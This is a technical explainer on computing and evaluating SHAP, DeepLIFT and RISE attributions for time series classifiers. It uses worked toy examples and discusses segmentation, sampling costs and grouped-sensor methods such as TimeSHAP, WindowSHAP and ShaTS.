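# SHAP, DeepLIFT and RISE for time series classifiers, compared with architecture-specific explanations

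## What an attribution for a time series classifier is

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage on one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a household's power use over a day. A time series classifier learns from labelled examples to give a whole series one label, such as "normal rhythm" or "arrhythmia". Most accurate classifiers are too complicated to understand by inspection. Attribution methods try to make up for this by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the label that the trained classifier gave it.

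Three general-purpose families of attribution methods were applied to other kinds of data before time series. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presented DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's activations on the real input with its activations on a neutral input, and tested it on handwritten digits and DNA sequences. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed hiding random parts of an image thousands of times and averaging the classifier's responses.

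### The input, the score and the map

A channel is one of the variables recorded over time, and a standard ECG has twelve of them. An input x is a table with D rows, one per channel, and T columns, one per time step. A classifier turns this table into one number per class, usually a probability. An explanation of a prediction concerns a single class, normally the predicted one, and the number for that class is called the score, f(x).

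An attribution map is a table with the same D by T shape as the input, with an entry φ(i, t) for channel i at step t. Each map is for one input and one class. A positive entry means that the value there raised the score, and a negative entry means that it lowered the score. Maps can be large even for short series. Each recording in FaceDetection, a common benchmark of brain recordings, has 144 channels and only 62 steps, which gives 8,928 entries. Many methods therefore compute one attribution for each coarser unit and copy it to every step inside that unit. A cell is one channel over one time step or one time window.

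To say that part of a series pushed the score up, we need a baseline x⁰ to compare against, a series that stands for "no information". SHAP papers call it the background and DeepLIFT papers call it the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and they used an all-black image for their digits. SHAP values and DeepLIFT scores add up over the whole map to f(x) − f(x⁰), the difference between the classifier's scores for the real input and the baseline, though only approximately when a method relies on sampling. RISE scores don't add up this way. Each is the classifier's average score over the random masks that left that part visible, so even a part that the classifier ignores usually gets a positive number, and only the ranking within a map is meaningful.

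### Four kinds of classifier

Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series. Training makes each filter respond to a local pattern, and later layers combine the responses. Many of the comparisons include InceptionTime, an ensemble of five such networks.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the series one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. Transformers use attention, in which every position takes a weighted mixture of all the others, so the computation grows with the square of the series length. ConvTran, a recent transformer for multichannel series, puts convolutional layers before the attention layers.

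MiniRocket computes features with fixed filters and trains only a linear classifier on them. Its predecessor, ROCKET, used 10,000 random filters. Dempster, Schmidt and Webb (2020), in *MINIROCKET*, replaced these with 84 fixed filters, each with nine weights that are either −1 or 2. MiniRocket stretches the filters to several widths and records, for each, the share of positions at which the filter's output exceeds a threshold. The linear classifier takes about 10,000 such shares as input. Training and testing on 109 benchmark datasets took under ten minutes, compared with more than four days on graphics processors for InceptionTime, and accuracy was close to the best then available. Anyone explaining time series classifiers has to expect models like this one, which are not trained by backpropagation.

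### What a method must have access to

The practical difference between attribution methods lies in how much of the classifier they need.

Query-only methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs. They send altered copies of the series to the classifier and record how the score changes. KernelSHAP, Shapley sampling and RISE all work this way, with KernelSHAP fitting a weighted linear regression to the recorded scores. These methods can explain anything that returns a score, even a program on someone else's server. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) pairs SHAP with ROCKET for this reason. The drawback is run time, since the classifier must run in full on every altered copy.

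Backpropagation methods need the network's layers or gradients. DeepLIFT runs the input and the baseline through the network, takes the difference in activation at every neuron, and passes shares of the output difference back through the layers to the input. It is fast because one backward pass produces the whole map, but this requires a rule for each type of layer in the network.

Architecture-specific methods each work for only one kind of model. Class activation maps, which project the output weights back onto the last convolutional layer, require a network that averages that layer over time just before the output. Attention weights exist only in models with attention.

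The name SHAP covers methods at more than one of these levels. Lundberg and Lee describe KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling as model-agnostic (usable on any model), and list Deep SHAP, which they built on DeepLIFT, among the model-specific approximations. If a paper reports "SHAP" without naming the variant, readers can't tell what access the method had to the model.

DeepLIFT causes more confusion because people often call it model-agnostic. The label is partly right, since DeepLIFT can be applied to many different networks without redesigning or retraining them, but it works only on differentiable networks whose layers are accessible. *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2020) accordingly classes it as model-specific, alongside class activation maps. *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) describes attribution methods in general as a famous category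 of model-agnostic approaches, but also lists the need for access to the model's internals as a drawback of the gradient-based ones.

DeepLIFT cannot explain a random forest, which is a vote among decision trees and has no activations to pass back. It cannot explain MiniRocket either, because MiniRocket's features are shares of positions above a threshold. Each share stays constant until some value crosses the threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) leaves gradient-based methods out of its experiments for this reason, since its models of interest include Hydra and MultiRocket, two relatives of MiniRocket. DeepLIFT could be run on a neural network trained to imitate MiniRocket, but the resulting map would explain that network rather than MiniRocket.

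### Why methods built for images need changes

Most of these methods run on a time series without modification, which is part of the problem, because they produce an attribution map whether or not it means anything.

Neighbouring time steps are strongly correlated, so hiding a single step of a smooth signal removes almost no information. It may also create a spike unlike anything in the training data, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* that a classifier's response to such an input is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Pixels have the same problem to a degree, and RISE already hides coarse patches instead of single pixels. The usual shortcut in SHAP makes the problem worse for time series, because it fills in hidden values as if they were independent of the visible ones, which is false for adjacent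 steps. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) add in *TSHAP* that scoring every step separately becomes prohibitively slow once a series is longer than about 100 steps. Grouping steps into windows helps with both the correlation and the running time.

Zero may be a meaningful value in a time series. Black pixels are a sensible way to represent missing information in an image of a white digit on a black background, but researchers commonly rescale each time series to have mean zero, which makes zero the average value. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) gives the example of power consumption, where an appliance that is switched off sits at the minimum of the rescaled series, somewhere below zero. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested whether zeros are uninformative by training ROCKET on 49 two-class datasets and giving each trained model a flat line of zeros. In 42 of the 49 cases, the model assigned a probability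 above 0.95 to one of the classes. Some of this may be overconfidence on a strange input, but a line that produces near-certainty is a bad stand-in for the absence of information whatever the cause.

Evidence may also be redundant. An ECG might contain ten similar abnormal beats when the classifier needs only one. Hiding any single beat then leaves the output unchanged, so a method that hides beats one at a time scores them all near zero. Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT partly to address this problem. In their example, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches one, then stays flat. When both inputs are one, removing either has no effect and the gradient is zero, although the output depends entirely on the two inputs.

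Sometimes the evidence for a classification is not located at particular time steps. Rezaei and Liu computed DeepLIFT maps for FordA, a dataset of engine recordings, and found the map over time steps hard to interpret, while the map over frequencies highlighted a few components. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) gives a possible reason. In a photograph, a nearer object blocks a farther one, so each pixel belongs to one object, but in a pulse sensor's signal the heartbeat and the interference add together, so every time step contains some of both. Results from Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues in *Time to Focus* (2022) are consistent with this explanation. They started with a series of zeros and restored the original points in order of their attribution scores until 90% of the predictions matched the original ones. This took 6% to 32% of the points on an ECG dataset and 33% to 90% on FordA, depending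 on the attribution method.

Finally, people cannot check the map by eye. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, point out that anybody can verify an explanation that highlights a rooster's comb in an image, whereas a time series often means nothing to a viewer without domain knowledge. Domain knowledge helps only to a degree, because the map is supposed to describe the classifier, and a heartbeat classifier may rely on something that no cardiologist would look at.

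An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the model's output depends on. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful attribution highlights the grass.

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with RISE, removes the parts of an input in order of their scores, highest first, and records the classifier's output after each removal. If the output falls quickly, the area under its curve is small, which counts in favour of the attribution.

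### Four cells

A toy case with two channels and two time windows illustrates these ideas and lets us compare the methods directly. It is small enough to work out by hand.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | a = 2 | b = 1 |
| Channel 2 | c = 1 | d = 1 |

The classifier's score for the class of interest is

f = max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.5c.

Channel 1 contributes only when its total over the two windows exceeds 1. Channel 2 counts at half weight in window 1, and d has no effect. For this input, f = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. For an all-zero baseline, f = 0, because a + b − 1 = −1 and the maximum replaces it with 0. If a method's scores add up to the difference between these two outputs, they therefore sum to 2.5, and a faithful method gives d a score of 0.

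One simple method sets each cell to zero in turn and measures how far the score falls. The score starts at 2.5 and falls by 2 without a, by 1 without b, by 0.5 without c, and not at all without d. These drops sum to 3.5, which is 1 more than the score being explained. Part of the score appears only when a and b together clear the threshold, and that part is counted in both of their drops. Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging a cell's effect over every order in which the cells could be added to the baseline.

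No way of dividing the score between a and b fully fixes this, because two numbers cannot show that the cells are combined and compared with a single threshold. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) objects to the whole approach because temporal models rely on relations between steps and variables, which are lost when each feature gets a single score. The objection is correct for the toy classifier. How much it matters for a real classifier depends on how much of the score comes from such combinations.

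Ranking the cells by their single drops also doesn't give the best result on the deletion test here. A map that ranks them this way gives the order a, b, c, d, and setting them to zero in that order takes the score from 2.5 to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The order a, c, b, d gives 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which falls faster and so does better on the test, even though hiding b alone lowers the score twice as much as hiding c alone. Once a is gone, b does not exceed the threshold on its own, so removing it second doesn't change the score.

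The baseline matters just as much. It could be all ones instead of zeros, since one might be the average value of every cell in some training set. The baseline score is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and only 1.0 remains to distribute. Only a differs from its baseline value, so a receives all of it, while b and c get zero although the classifier uses both.

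## Computing Shapley values for a sequence

The Shapley value goes back to the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in the early 1950s. When SHAP applies it to a classifier's score, the players are parts of the series, such as time steps, windows, channels or cells. A coalition S is a set of players that stay visible while all the others take replacement values, and v(S) is the classifier's score for the resulting series. With M players, the Shapley value of player i is

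φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all M! orders of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in score when i joins S. If the players are revealed one at a time, φ(i) is therefore the average change in score when i is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

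This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the score with every player visible minus the score with none visible. Symmetry requires equal values for two players that change the score equally in every coalition. The null-player axiom requires a value of zero for a player that never changes the score. Additivity requires that, when a score is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values for those two. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different set, whose main addition is consistency, which requires that a player's value not fall if a change to the model raises the player's effect in some coalitions and lowers it in none. They showed that any other way of splitting a score into one number per player violates either consistency or efficiency.

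This uniqueness holds only for a given v, and the axioms don't determine which v to use. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the classifier's average score over inputs that share the visible values. That average is hard to compute, so they proposed approximating it by drawing the hidden values independently of the visible ones, or by setting each hidden value to its average and running the classifier once. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for movement, ECG and audio data, treats these choices as different games, each with its own correct Shapley values. The arithmetic below sets hidden cells to zero.

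### The four cells again

The classifier from the previous section computes f = max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.5c, with a = 2 and b = c = d = 1. Revealing c always adds 0.5 and revealing d adds nothing, so only the order of a and b matters.

| Order | Gain from a | Gain from b |
|---|---|---|
| a before b | 1 (score part rises from 0 to 1) | 1 (from 1 to 2) |
| b before a | 2 (from 0 to 2) | 0 (stays at 0) |
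| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each case covers 12 of the 24 possible orders, so the Shapley values are a = 1.5, b = 0.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0, which sum to 2.5. They split the point that requires both a and b, which the single drops counted twice. The values of b and c are equal because b adds nothing until a is visible.

### What exact values cost

Each Shapley value involves 2^(M−1) coalitions that leave the player out, as *ShaTS* (2025) notes for its explanations of anomaly detectors in industrial networks, and each coalition must be scored again with the player added. The players share these scores, so 2^M classifier runs are enough for all the Shapley values, which is 16 runs for the four cells. The documentation for *Shapley Value Sampling* in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, gives M × M! runs for going through every order of the players and recommends this only for fewer than seven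 players. Seven players would take 35,280 runs this way, compared with 128 using coalitions.

Evaluating even 2^M coalitions is usually infeasible for real series. The ten-second ECGs that Kim and Park (2026) use in *GroupSegment-SHAP* have 12 channels and 1,000 time steps. Treating every channel-step pair as a player gives 12,000 players, and the number of coalitions has more than 3,600 digits. Cutting the series into 20 windows, each covering all channels, leaves 2^20 = 1,048,576 coalitions. A classifier that scores 10,000 series a second would evaluate them in under two minutes, which is acceptable for one explanation but not for a whole test set. Thirty windows would take about 30 hours. Giving each channel its own 20 windows produces 240 players, which makes exact computation infeasible again.

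### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages over many random orders of the players instead of every possible order. For each sampled order, it starts from the baseline series, restores the players one at a time, runs the classifier after each, and credits each player with the change in score. It then averages each player's credits across the sampled orders.

Within one order, the changes add up to exactly f(x) − f(x⁰), so the averages do too, however few orders the method draws. The sum is approximate only when a method draws a separate sample for each player, as in the version Lundberg and Lee describe. Permutation sampling also gives zero credit to any player that has no effect on the classifier's output, since that player's change is zero in every order.

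*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), which concerns the value of training examples, gives the estimator's general properties: it is unbiased, it needs one model evaluation per player per order, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. In the toy case, a contributes 1 or 2 with equal probability, so 25 random orders leave a typical error of 0.1 on its value of 1.5. The error on b is equal and opposite, and the values of c and d are exact.

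Captum draws 25 orders by default. That means 500 classifier runs for 20 windows and 300,000 for 12,000 cells.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the values at once by regression:

1. Draw a set of coalitions and run the classifier on the partly hidden series for each.
2. Describe each coalition by M zeros and ones, with a one for every visible player.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) as a constant plus the sum of the coefficients of the visible players, minimising the squared error with a weight on each coalition.
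4. Report the coefficients as the Shapley values.

The weight on a coalition is the Shapley kernel,

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. It is large for coalitions with almost no players or almost all of them. With 20 players, a coalition of one has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. For the empty and full coalitions the weight is infinite, which forces the constant to equal the baseline score and the coefficients to add up to f(x) − f(x⁰).

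A regression on all 2^M coalitions with these weights returns the exact Shapley values. Because the weight depends only on a coalition's size, the fitted gap φ(i) − φ(j) between two players is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all coalitions T that contain neither player. The kernel gives every size of T the same total weight in this average, and the gap between the two Shapley values is the same weighted average. Since the fitted coefficients also have the same sum as the Shapley values, each coefficient equals the corresponding Shapley value.

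The toy four-player regression confirms this. There, a exceeds each of b and c by 1, and d by 1.5. The four values sum to 2.5, so 4a − 3.5 = 2.5 and a = 1.5.

In practice, the regression uses a sample of coalitions. Captum's source code picks a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1 / (k(M − k)) and then a random coalition of that size. This sampling already accounts for the kernel, so all sampled coalitions get equal weight. The empty and full coalitions get a weight of 1,000,000 in place of infinity. Lundberg and Lee found that this joint regression reaches a similar accuracy with fewer classifier runs than sampling separately for each player.

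### More players than samples

A regression with M coefficients and a constant needs at least M + 1 different coalitions to have a single solution. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data perfectly.

Suppose KernelSHAP sampled only three coalitions in the toy case: the empty one (score 0), the full one (2.5) and {a, b} (2). These scores imply only that a + b = 2 and c + d = 0.5. The true values satisfy both equations, but so do a = b = 1 and c = d = 0.25. Standard least-squares routines break such ties by choosing the smallest coefficients, here the second set. Cell d then receives as much credit as c, although the classifier ignores d.

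The default settings of common libraries risk giving a time series too few samples. Captum's *KernelShap* treats every value in the input as a player unless the user supplies a grouping. Its function signature sets 25 samples, though the description gives the default as 50. Two of the 25 go to the empty and full coalitions, so an input with 12,000 cells would be scored from 23 informative runs. In the smallest-coefficient solution, each cell's score then depends only on which of those random coalitions included it, and the map is mostly noise. Even with the values grouped into 20 windows, 25 samples barely exceed the 21 unknowns.

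The SHAP library defaults to 2M + 2,048 samples, which is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 players.

| Players | M | All coalitions | SHAP default samples | Captum default samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 12 | 4,096 | 2,072 | 25 |
| Windows | 20 | about 1 million | 2,088 | 25 |
| Windows within each channel | 240 | about 10^72 | 2,528 | 25 |
| Single cells | 12,000 | about 10^3612 | 26,048 | 25 |

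For single cells, SHAP's default sample count gives a solvable regression with about two samples per unknown. But since version 0.47.0, the library has kept only ten players by default, selecting them with a penalised regression. An ECG map over 12,000 cells would therefore have at most ten non-zero entries, and a map over 20 windows would show at least ten windows at zero even if the classifier used all of them. Users can raise the limit through the `l1_reg` setting. Run time also grows with the background data, because the library fills in the hidden players from every background series and averages the scores. With 100 background series, the 2,088 coalitions for 20 windows require 208,800 classifier runs. For larger problems, the documentation suggests using a single reference series or a small set of cluster centres.

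Shapley estimates can be inaccurate even when there are enough coalitions to solve for them. Papillon and colleagues measured this error on synthetic movement data with 68 players (17 joints in each of 4 windows) by estimating the same Shapley values twice with different random coalitions. One minus the correlation between the two sets was about 0.12 with 8,192 coalitions and about 0.03 with 32,768. This fourfold drop is consistent with square-root convergence, since one minus the correlation tracks the squared error. The SHAP default for 68 players is 2,184 coalitions, about a quarter of 8,192.

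Published comparisons have the same problem. In a timing experiment on electricity-transformer data, Kim and Park ran KernelSHAP with 896 cells as players (7 variables by 128 steps) and between 10 and 50 samples. It was by far the fastest method they tried, at 0.026 seconds per explanation, but 50 samples are too few for any regression to separate the contributions of 896 players.

### TimeSHAP and pruning

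TimeSHAP reduces the number of players by merging old events. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) introduced it to explain a bank's fraud detector, a recurrent network that reads a client's logins, transactions and account changes in order. Standard KernelSHAP altered only the latest event and left the network's memory of earlier events unchanged, so it gave the latest event all the credit. TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence, replacing hidden events with average feature values, and can use events, features or single cells as players.

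The median sequence in their sample had about 139 events. Their budget of 32,000 coalitions is a negligible fraction of the 2^139 possible ones, so they added a pruning step before the regression. It works backwards from the most recent event, at each position splitting the sequence into an older block and a recent block and treating these as the only two players, which takes four coalitions. The search stops once the older block's Shapley value falls below a tolerance η in absolute value. The regression then treats the older block as a single player and each recent event as its own player. The number of coalitions the search evaluates grows only linearly with the length of the sequence.

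If the two windows in the four-cell example are the events, the older window adds 1.5 when revealed first and 2.5 when revealed second. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.0 out of a total of 2.5, so TimeSHAP would not prune it.

On 1,000 sequences that the detector had flagged as fraud, a pruning tolerance of 0.025 cut the median length from 138.5 players to 14. The share of sequences short enough for exact enumeration rose from 10% to 58%. Bento and colleagues also ran TimeSHAP ten times and divided the standard deviation of the values by their mean. This ratio fell from 1.71 without pruning to 0.98 with it, which is still a considerable spread, though events with values near zero inflate the ratio.

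Pruning assumes that only a few recent events matter and that recurrent networks seldom retain information from the distant past. If this is false for a sequence, the older block keeps a large value and the search continues further back, so the usual result is a smaller reduction in computation rather than a wrong map. One sequence still had 1,130 players after pruning. A more serious weakness is that the test uses only the block's net value, so two old events that push the score in opposite directions can cancel, and pruning then hides both.

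The assumption that recent steps matter most also suits fraud detection better than most time series classification. A fraud detector classifies the latest transaction, whereas the label of an ECG applies to the whole recording, and an abnormal beat in the first second counts as much as one in the last. A convolutional network that averages over time gives recent steps no extra weight, so pruning the oldest steps is of little use for it.

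For cell-level maps, TimeSHAP first scores events and features, then treats each cell where an important event meets an important feature as its own player. It groups the remaining cells into one player for the rest of each important event, one for the rest of each important feature, one for the pruned block and one for everything else. For example, with 60 events and 10 features, two important events and three important features reduce 600 cells to 13 players, which form 8,192 possible coalitions.

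### Faster estimators since 2025

Most of the recent speed-ups for time series also come from having fewer players. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) say that scoring whole segments drastically cuts SHAP's running time (*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*). Kim and Park group related variables and split each group's timeline where its distribution shifts, then use ordinary permutation sampling. On the transformer data, this grouping left about 24 players instead of 896 cells. At their largest sampling budget, an explanation took 0.47 seconds, against 2.0 seconds for TimeSHAP.

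TSHAP, Le Nguyen and Ifrim's 2025 method, took about the same time, 0.47 seconds. They designed it to compute exact values, but Kim and Park ran it on a sampling budget like the other methods, so their figure does not measure the exact version. The budgets are also hard to compare, because Kim and Park describe them as equal numbers of model queries, but in their cost analysis they multiply the budget by the number of players for their own method. KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds, which suggests that it ran the model far less often than the other methods did.

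*ShaTS* changes the sampling as well as the players. A player is equally likely to enter at any place in a random order, so each coalition size contributes equally to its Shapley value. With 20 windows, the empty coalition has the same weight in a window's Shapley value as all 92,378 coalitions of nine other windows combined. *ShaTS* therefore samples coalitions separately at each size and averages the results across sizes, which guarantees that the sample includes the rare small and large coalitions.

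FastSHAP (2022) avoids fitting a new regression for every input by training a neural network to output Shapley values directly, with KernelSHAP's squared error as the training objective. After training, one pass through the network explains a new series. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) notes that the accuracy depends on how flexible the network is and how much training data is available.

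General-purpose estimators are also still improving. *ShapleyOG* (2026) compares several of them on fifteen games with 13 to 111 players. A series cut into windows has a number of players in that range, but the games come from text, images and tables, not time series.

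## Choosing the units: time steps, windows, channels or shapes

Merging time steps into larger players reduces the computation needed for Shapley values, but it also changes what they mean. A player's time steps are all revealed together, so its value is the average change in the classifier's score from revealing the whole group. Using windows as players shows when the evidence occurs, and using channels shows which sensor recorded it.

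### The same series with different players

In the four-cell example, window 1 has a Shapley value of 2.0 and window 2 has 0.5. If the two channels are the players instead, channel 1 gets 2.0 and channel 2 gets 0.5, but the match is a coincidence. Window 1 combines a with c, which the classifier uses separately, and channel 1 combines a with b, which the classifier adds together before applying a threshold.

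Adding up the values of the single cells in each window gives the same totals here, for example 1.5 + 0.5 for window 1. This always works when the score is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two cells, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a score is 1 when three particular cells are all visible and 0 otherwise, and that two of the cells are in window 1 and the third is in window 2. With cells as players, only the last of the three to appear changes the score, so each gets a third and the cells of window 1 add up to two thirds. With windows as players, only the last window to appear changes the score, so each window gets a half. Both answers are correct, but for different games, because the cell game includes coalitions in which window 1 is partly visible and the window game does not.

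*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) also uses frequency bands and summary statistics of the series as units. Hiding a frequency band removes those frequencies from the entire series, which suits a classifier of engine recordings better than hiding half a second of sound.

### Fixed and adaptive windows

Making every time step a player can produce misleading detail. Suppose a bump lasting 100 steps raises the score by 0.5. If the steps share the credit equally, each gets 0.005, which can easily be smaller than the error of a sampled estimate. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) cites this splitting of credit among dependent neighbours as a reason to merge them, and proposes three ways to do it.

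Stationary WindowSHAP cuts each channel into windows of equal length and treats each window of each channel as one player in the Shapley calculation. It was tested on hospital records of patients with brain injuries, which have 62 variables over 120 hours, or 7,440 cells. KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory to explain a prediction on this dataset. Merging every ten hours into one window reduced the number of players to 744 and cut the processor time by 80%.

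Fixed boundaries may cut an important event in two, so the sliding version moves a single window along the series. At each position, every channel has two players, the part inside the window and the part outside. Each window's value is divided equally among its time steps, and a step's score is the average of its shares over all the windows that cover it. Since each position is a separate game, the scores need not add up to f(x) − f(x⁰). For example, if the classifier's output is 1 when three separate windows of a single channel are all visible and 0 otherwise, each window gets 0.5 in its game against the rest of the series, and the three values sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

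The dynamic version starts with one window per channel, computes the Shapley values, and halves every window whose value exceeds a threshold δ. It repeats this until no window exceeds δ or the number of windows reaches a limit. Unimportant stretches therefore stay in long windows, which reduces computation. In an example from intensive care, this method split a patient's heart rate into two halves. The earlier half lowered the predicted risk of death, and the later half raised it.

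If the two halves in that example had cancelled exactly, the undivided window would have had a value of zero and the algorithm would never have split it. Nayebi and colleagues treat cancellation between neighbours as an advantage, because it removes the spurious positive and negative scores that KernelSHAP scatters over adjacent steps. This is reasonable for noise, but cancellation also hides real effects of opposite sign, as pruning does in TimeSHAP. The published algorithm also compares the signed value with δ, so it never splits a strongly negative window. No single δ suits every input, as the developers acknowledge, because the values add up to the model's output and so vary in size with it.

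They evaluated the three versions on recurrent networks for three clinical datasets, using 50 test samples from each. They altered the time steps with the highest scores and measured how much the network's loss rose. On high-resolution monitoring data from brain-injury patients, the loss rose more than twice as much with windows as with KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. On the hospital records, windows did about as well as TimeSHAP, and on the intensive-care data KernelSHAP did slightly better on one of the two tests. The advantage of windows is therefore clearer in reducing computation than in improving accuracy.

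### Where to cut the series

In September 2025, Papadeas and colleagues tested whether placing segment boundaries where a signal changes gives better explanations than cutting the series into equal lengths. They tried seven algorithms that search for change points or recurring patterns. Their classifiers were MiniRocket, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network), a random forest, and QUANT, which feeds quantiles of the series to a set of decision trees. The five datasets covered hand gestures, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise and the brightness of stars, with 150 to 4,767 steps per series. They filled in hidden segments with either zeros or the average training series, and scored the resulting explanations with two removal tests, InterpretTime and AUC Difference.

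For most pairs of classifier and dataset, the choice of segmentation or baseline made little difference. Equal-length segments did as well as or better than most of the other algorithms and required no computation. One reason is that the other algorithms often produced segments of nearly equal length. The study is therefore better evidence that these algorithms add little on such datasets than that segment boundaries never matter.

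Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the algorithm. This is plausible, since a few long segments mix evidence with irrelevant steps and many short ones are harder to estimate. But their reported comparisons vary the algorithm, the baseline and the test, and none varies only the number of segments, so this conclusion has less support than the one about equal lengths.

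For the ResNet on star brightness, the exceptions were three algorithms (binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian) that cut the series into very uneven pieces. They did worse than the others when hidden segments were set to zero and InterpretTime replaced the removed values with random noise, but better when InterpretTime used the overall mean, especially with the average series as the baseline.

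The other two exceptions were MiniRocket on the GunPoint gestures and on the weightlifting data, where the choice of baseline mattered more than the segment boundaries. The average series did better than zeros on AUC Difference for every segmentation. On InterpretTime, zeros did better for GunPoint, and the better baseline for the weightlifting data depended on the replacement values. So equal-length segments are a sensible default, but these results don't clearly show what to do in the exceptional cases.

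### Dividing a segment's value by its length

A Shapley value for a segment is a single number, but removal tests rank individual time steps. The simplest solution copies the segment's value φ(S) to each of its steps. The steps then add up to |S| × φ(S), where |S| is the number of steps, and this equals φ(S) only if the segment has one step. To restore the total, suppose that every step gets the same share s. Then |S| × s = φ(S), so

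φ(t) = φ(S) / |S| for every step t in S.

Papadeas and colleagues present this normalisation as new, although Nayebi and colleagues had already used the same formula for their windows.

Consider a short segment of 5 steps with a value of 0.3 and a long segment of 50 steps with a value of 0.5. Copying the values puts all 50 steps of the long segment ahead of the short one, 0.5 against 0.3. Dividing by length gives 0.06 per step for the short segment and 0.01 for the long one, which reverses the ranking. If each segment's effect is spread evenly over its steps and the effects simply add up, removing steps in the two orders has these results:

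| Steps removed | Score left, values copied | Score left, values divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 |

The second order removes the evidence much faster, so it scores better on a deletion test, even though both maps come from the same two Shapley values.

Dividing by segment length raised the evaluation scores in the large majority of Papadeas and colleagues' comparisons. The gains were largest on the eye-movement and star-brightness data, where segment lengths varied most. When segments are equally long, division rescales every step by nearly the same factor, so the ranking and the scores barely change.

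The formula assumes that the evidence is spread evenly within a segment, which can't be confirmed from the Shapley value. If the long segment's 0.5 came from a spike of 5 steps, each of those steps should get 0.1, more than any step in the short segment, but division gives them 0.01 and ranks them last. Finer segments around the spike would solve this but increase the number of players.

### Groups of sensors

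In industrial monitoring, an engineer needs to know which device to inspect, and a device may supply several columns of data. *ShaTS* therefore fixes the groups before computing any Shapley values. A group can be all the readings from one time step, one device or one stage of the plant. The usual alternative is to compute a value for each reading and then add up the values for each device.

The experiments used SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant that researchers attacked 36 times while recording its sensors and actuators. A bidirectional LSTM read ten seconds of data at a time and detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each detected attack, the experimenters checked whether the device with the highest average contribution was the one under attack. It was for 14 of the 21 attacks when devices were the players, compared with 6 when the experimenters added up KernelSHAP values.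 When the plant's six stages were the players, the highest-ranked stage was correct for 19 attacks, compared with 8 for the summed KernelSHAP values.

In one attack on a chemical sensor, the device-level explanation assigned 91.7% of the attribution to that sensor, while the summed KernelSHAP values assigned it 17.8%. In another attack, on a valve, the device-level explanation assigned more to a neighbouring valve, but the stage-level explanation identified the correct part of the plant.

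Part of the gap may come from sampling rather than from the grouping. KernelSHAP estimated 690 values (69 features at 10 moments) from 3,428 coalitions, about five per value, while the grouped method used 880 coalitions for each of its 44 devices, or 38,720 in total. A fairer test of the grouping would give both methods enough coalitions to converge. The detector also may not have relied on the attacked device. An attack on one valve soon changes water levels and flows elsewhere, and a faithful explanation might highlight those instead.

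The grouped method explained windows of up to 60 seconds in almost the same time as short ones, because it always had 44 players. KernelSHAP's number of players grew with the window, so its run time soon exceeded the one second available before the next reading.

### Blocks of channels and time

Grouping by device requires someone who knows the plant. GroupSegment-SHAP, a four-step method by Kim and Park, instead derives the groups from data and segments each group's timeline separately.

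The first step measures how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(d, d′) = trace(H K_d H K_d′) / (n − 1)²

K_d is a table comparing n sampled values of channel d. An entry is close to 1 when two values are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. H is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The result is large when samples that are alike in one channel tend to be alike in the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure also detects relationships such as one channel being the square of another. A clustering algorithm, run once on the training data, then groups strongly dependent channels. For twelve-lead ECGs, it produced four pairs of leads and left the other four on their own.

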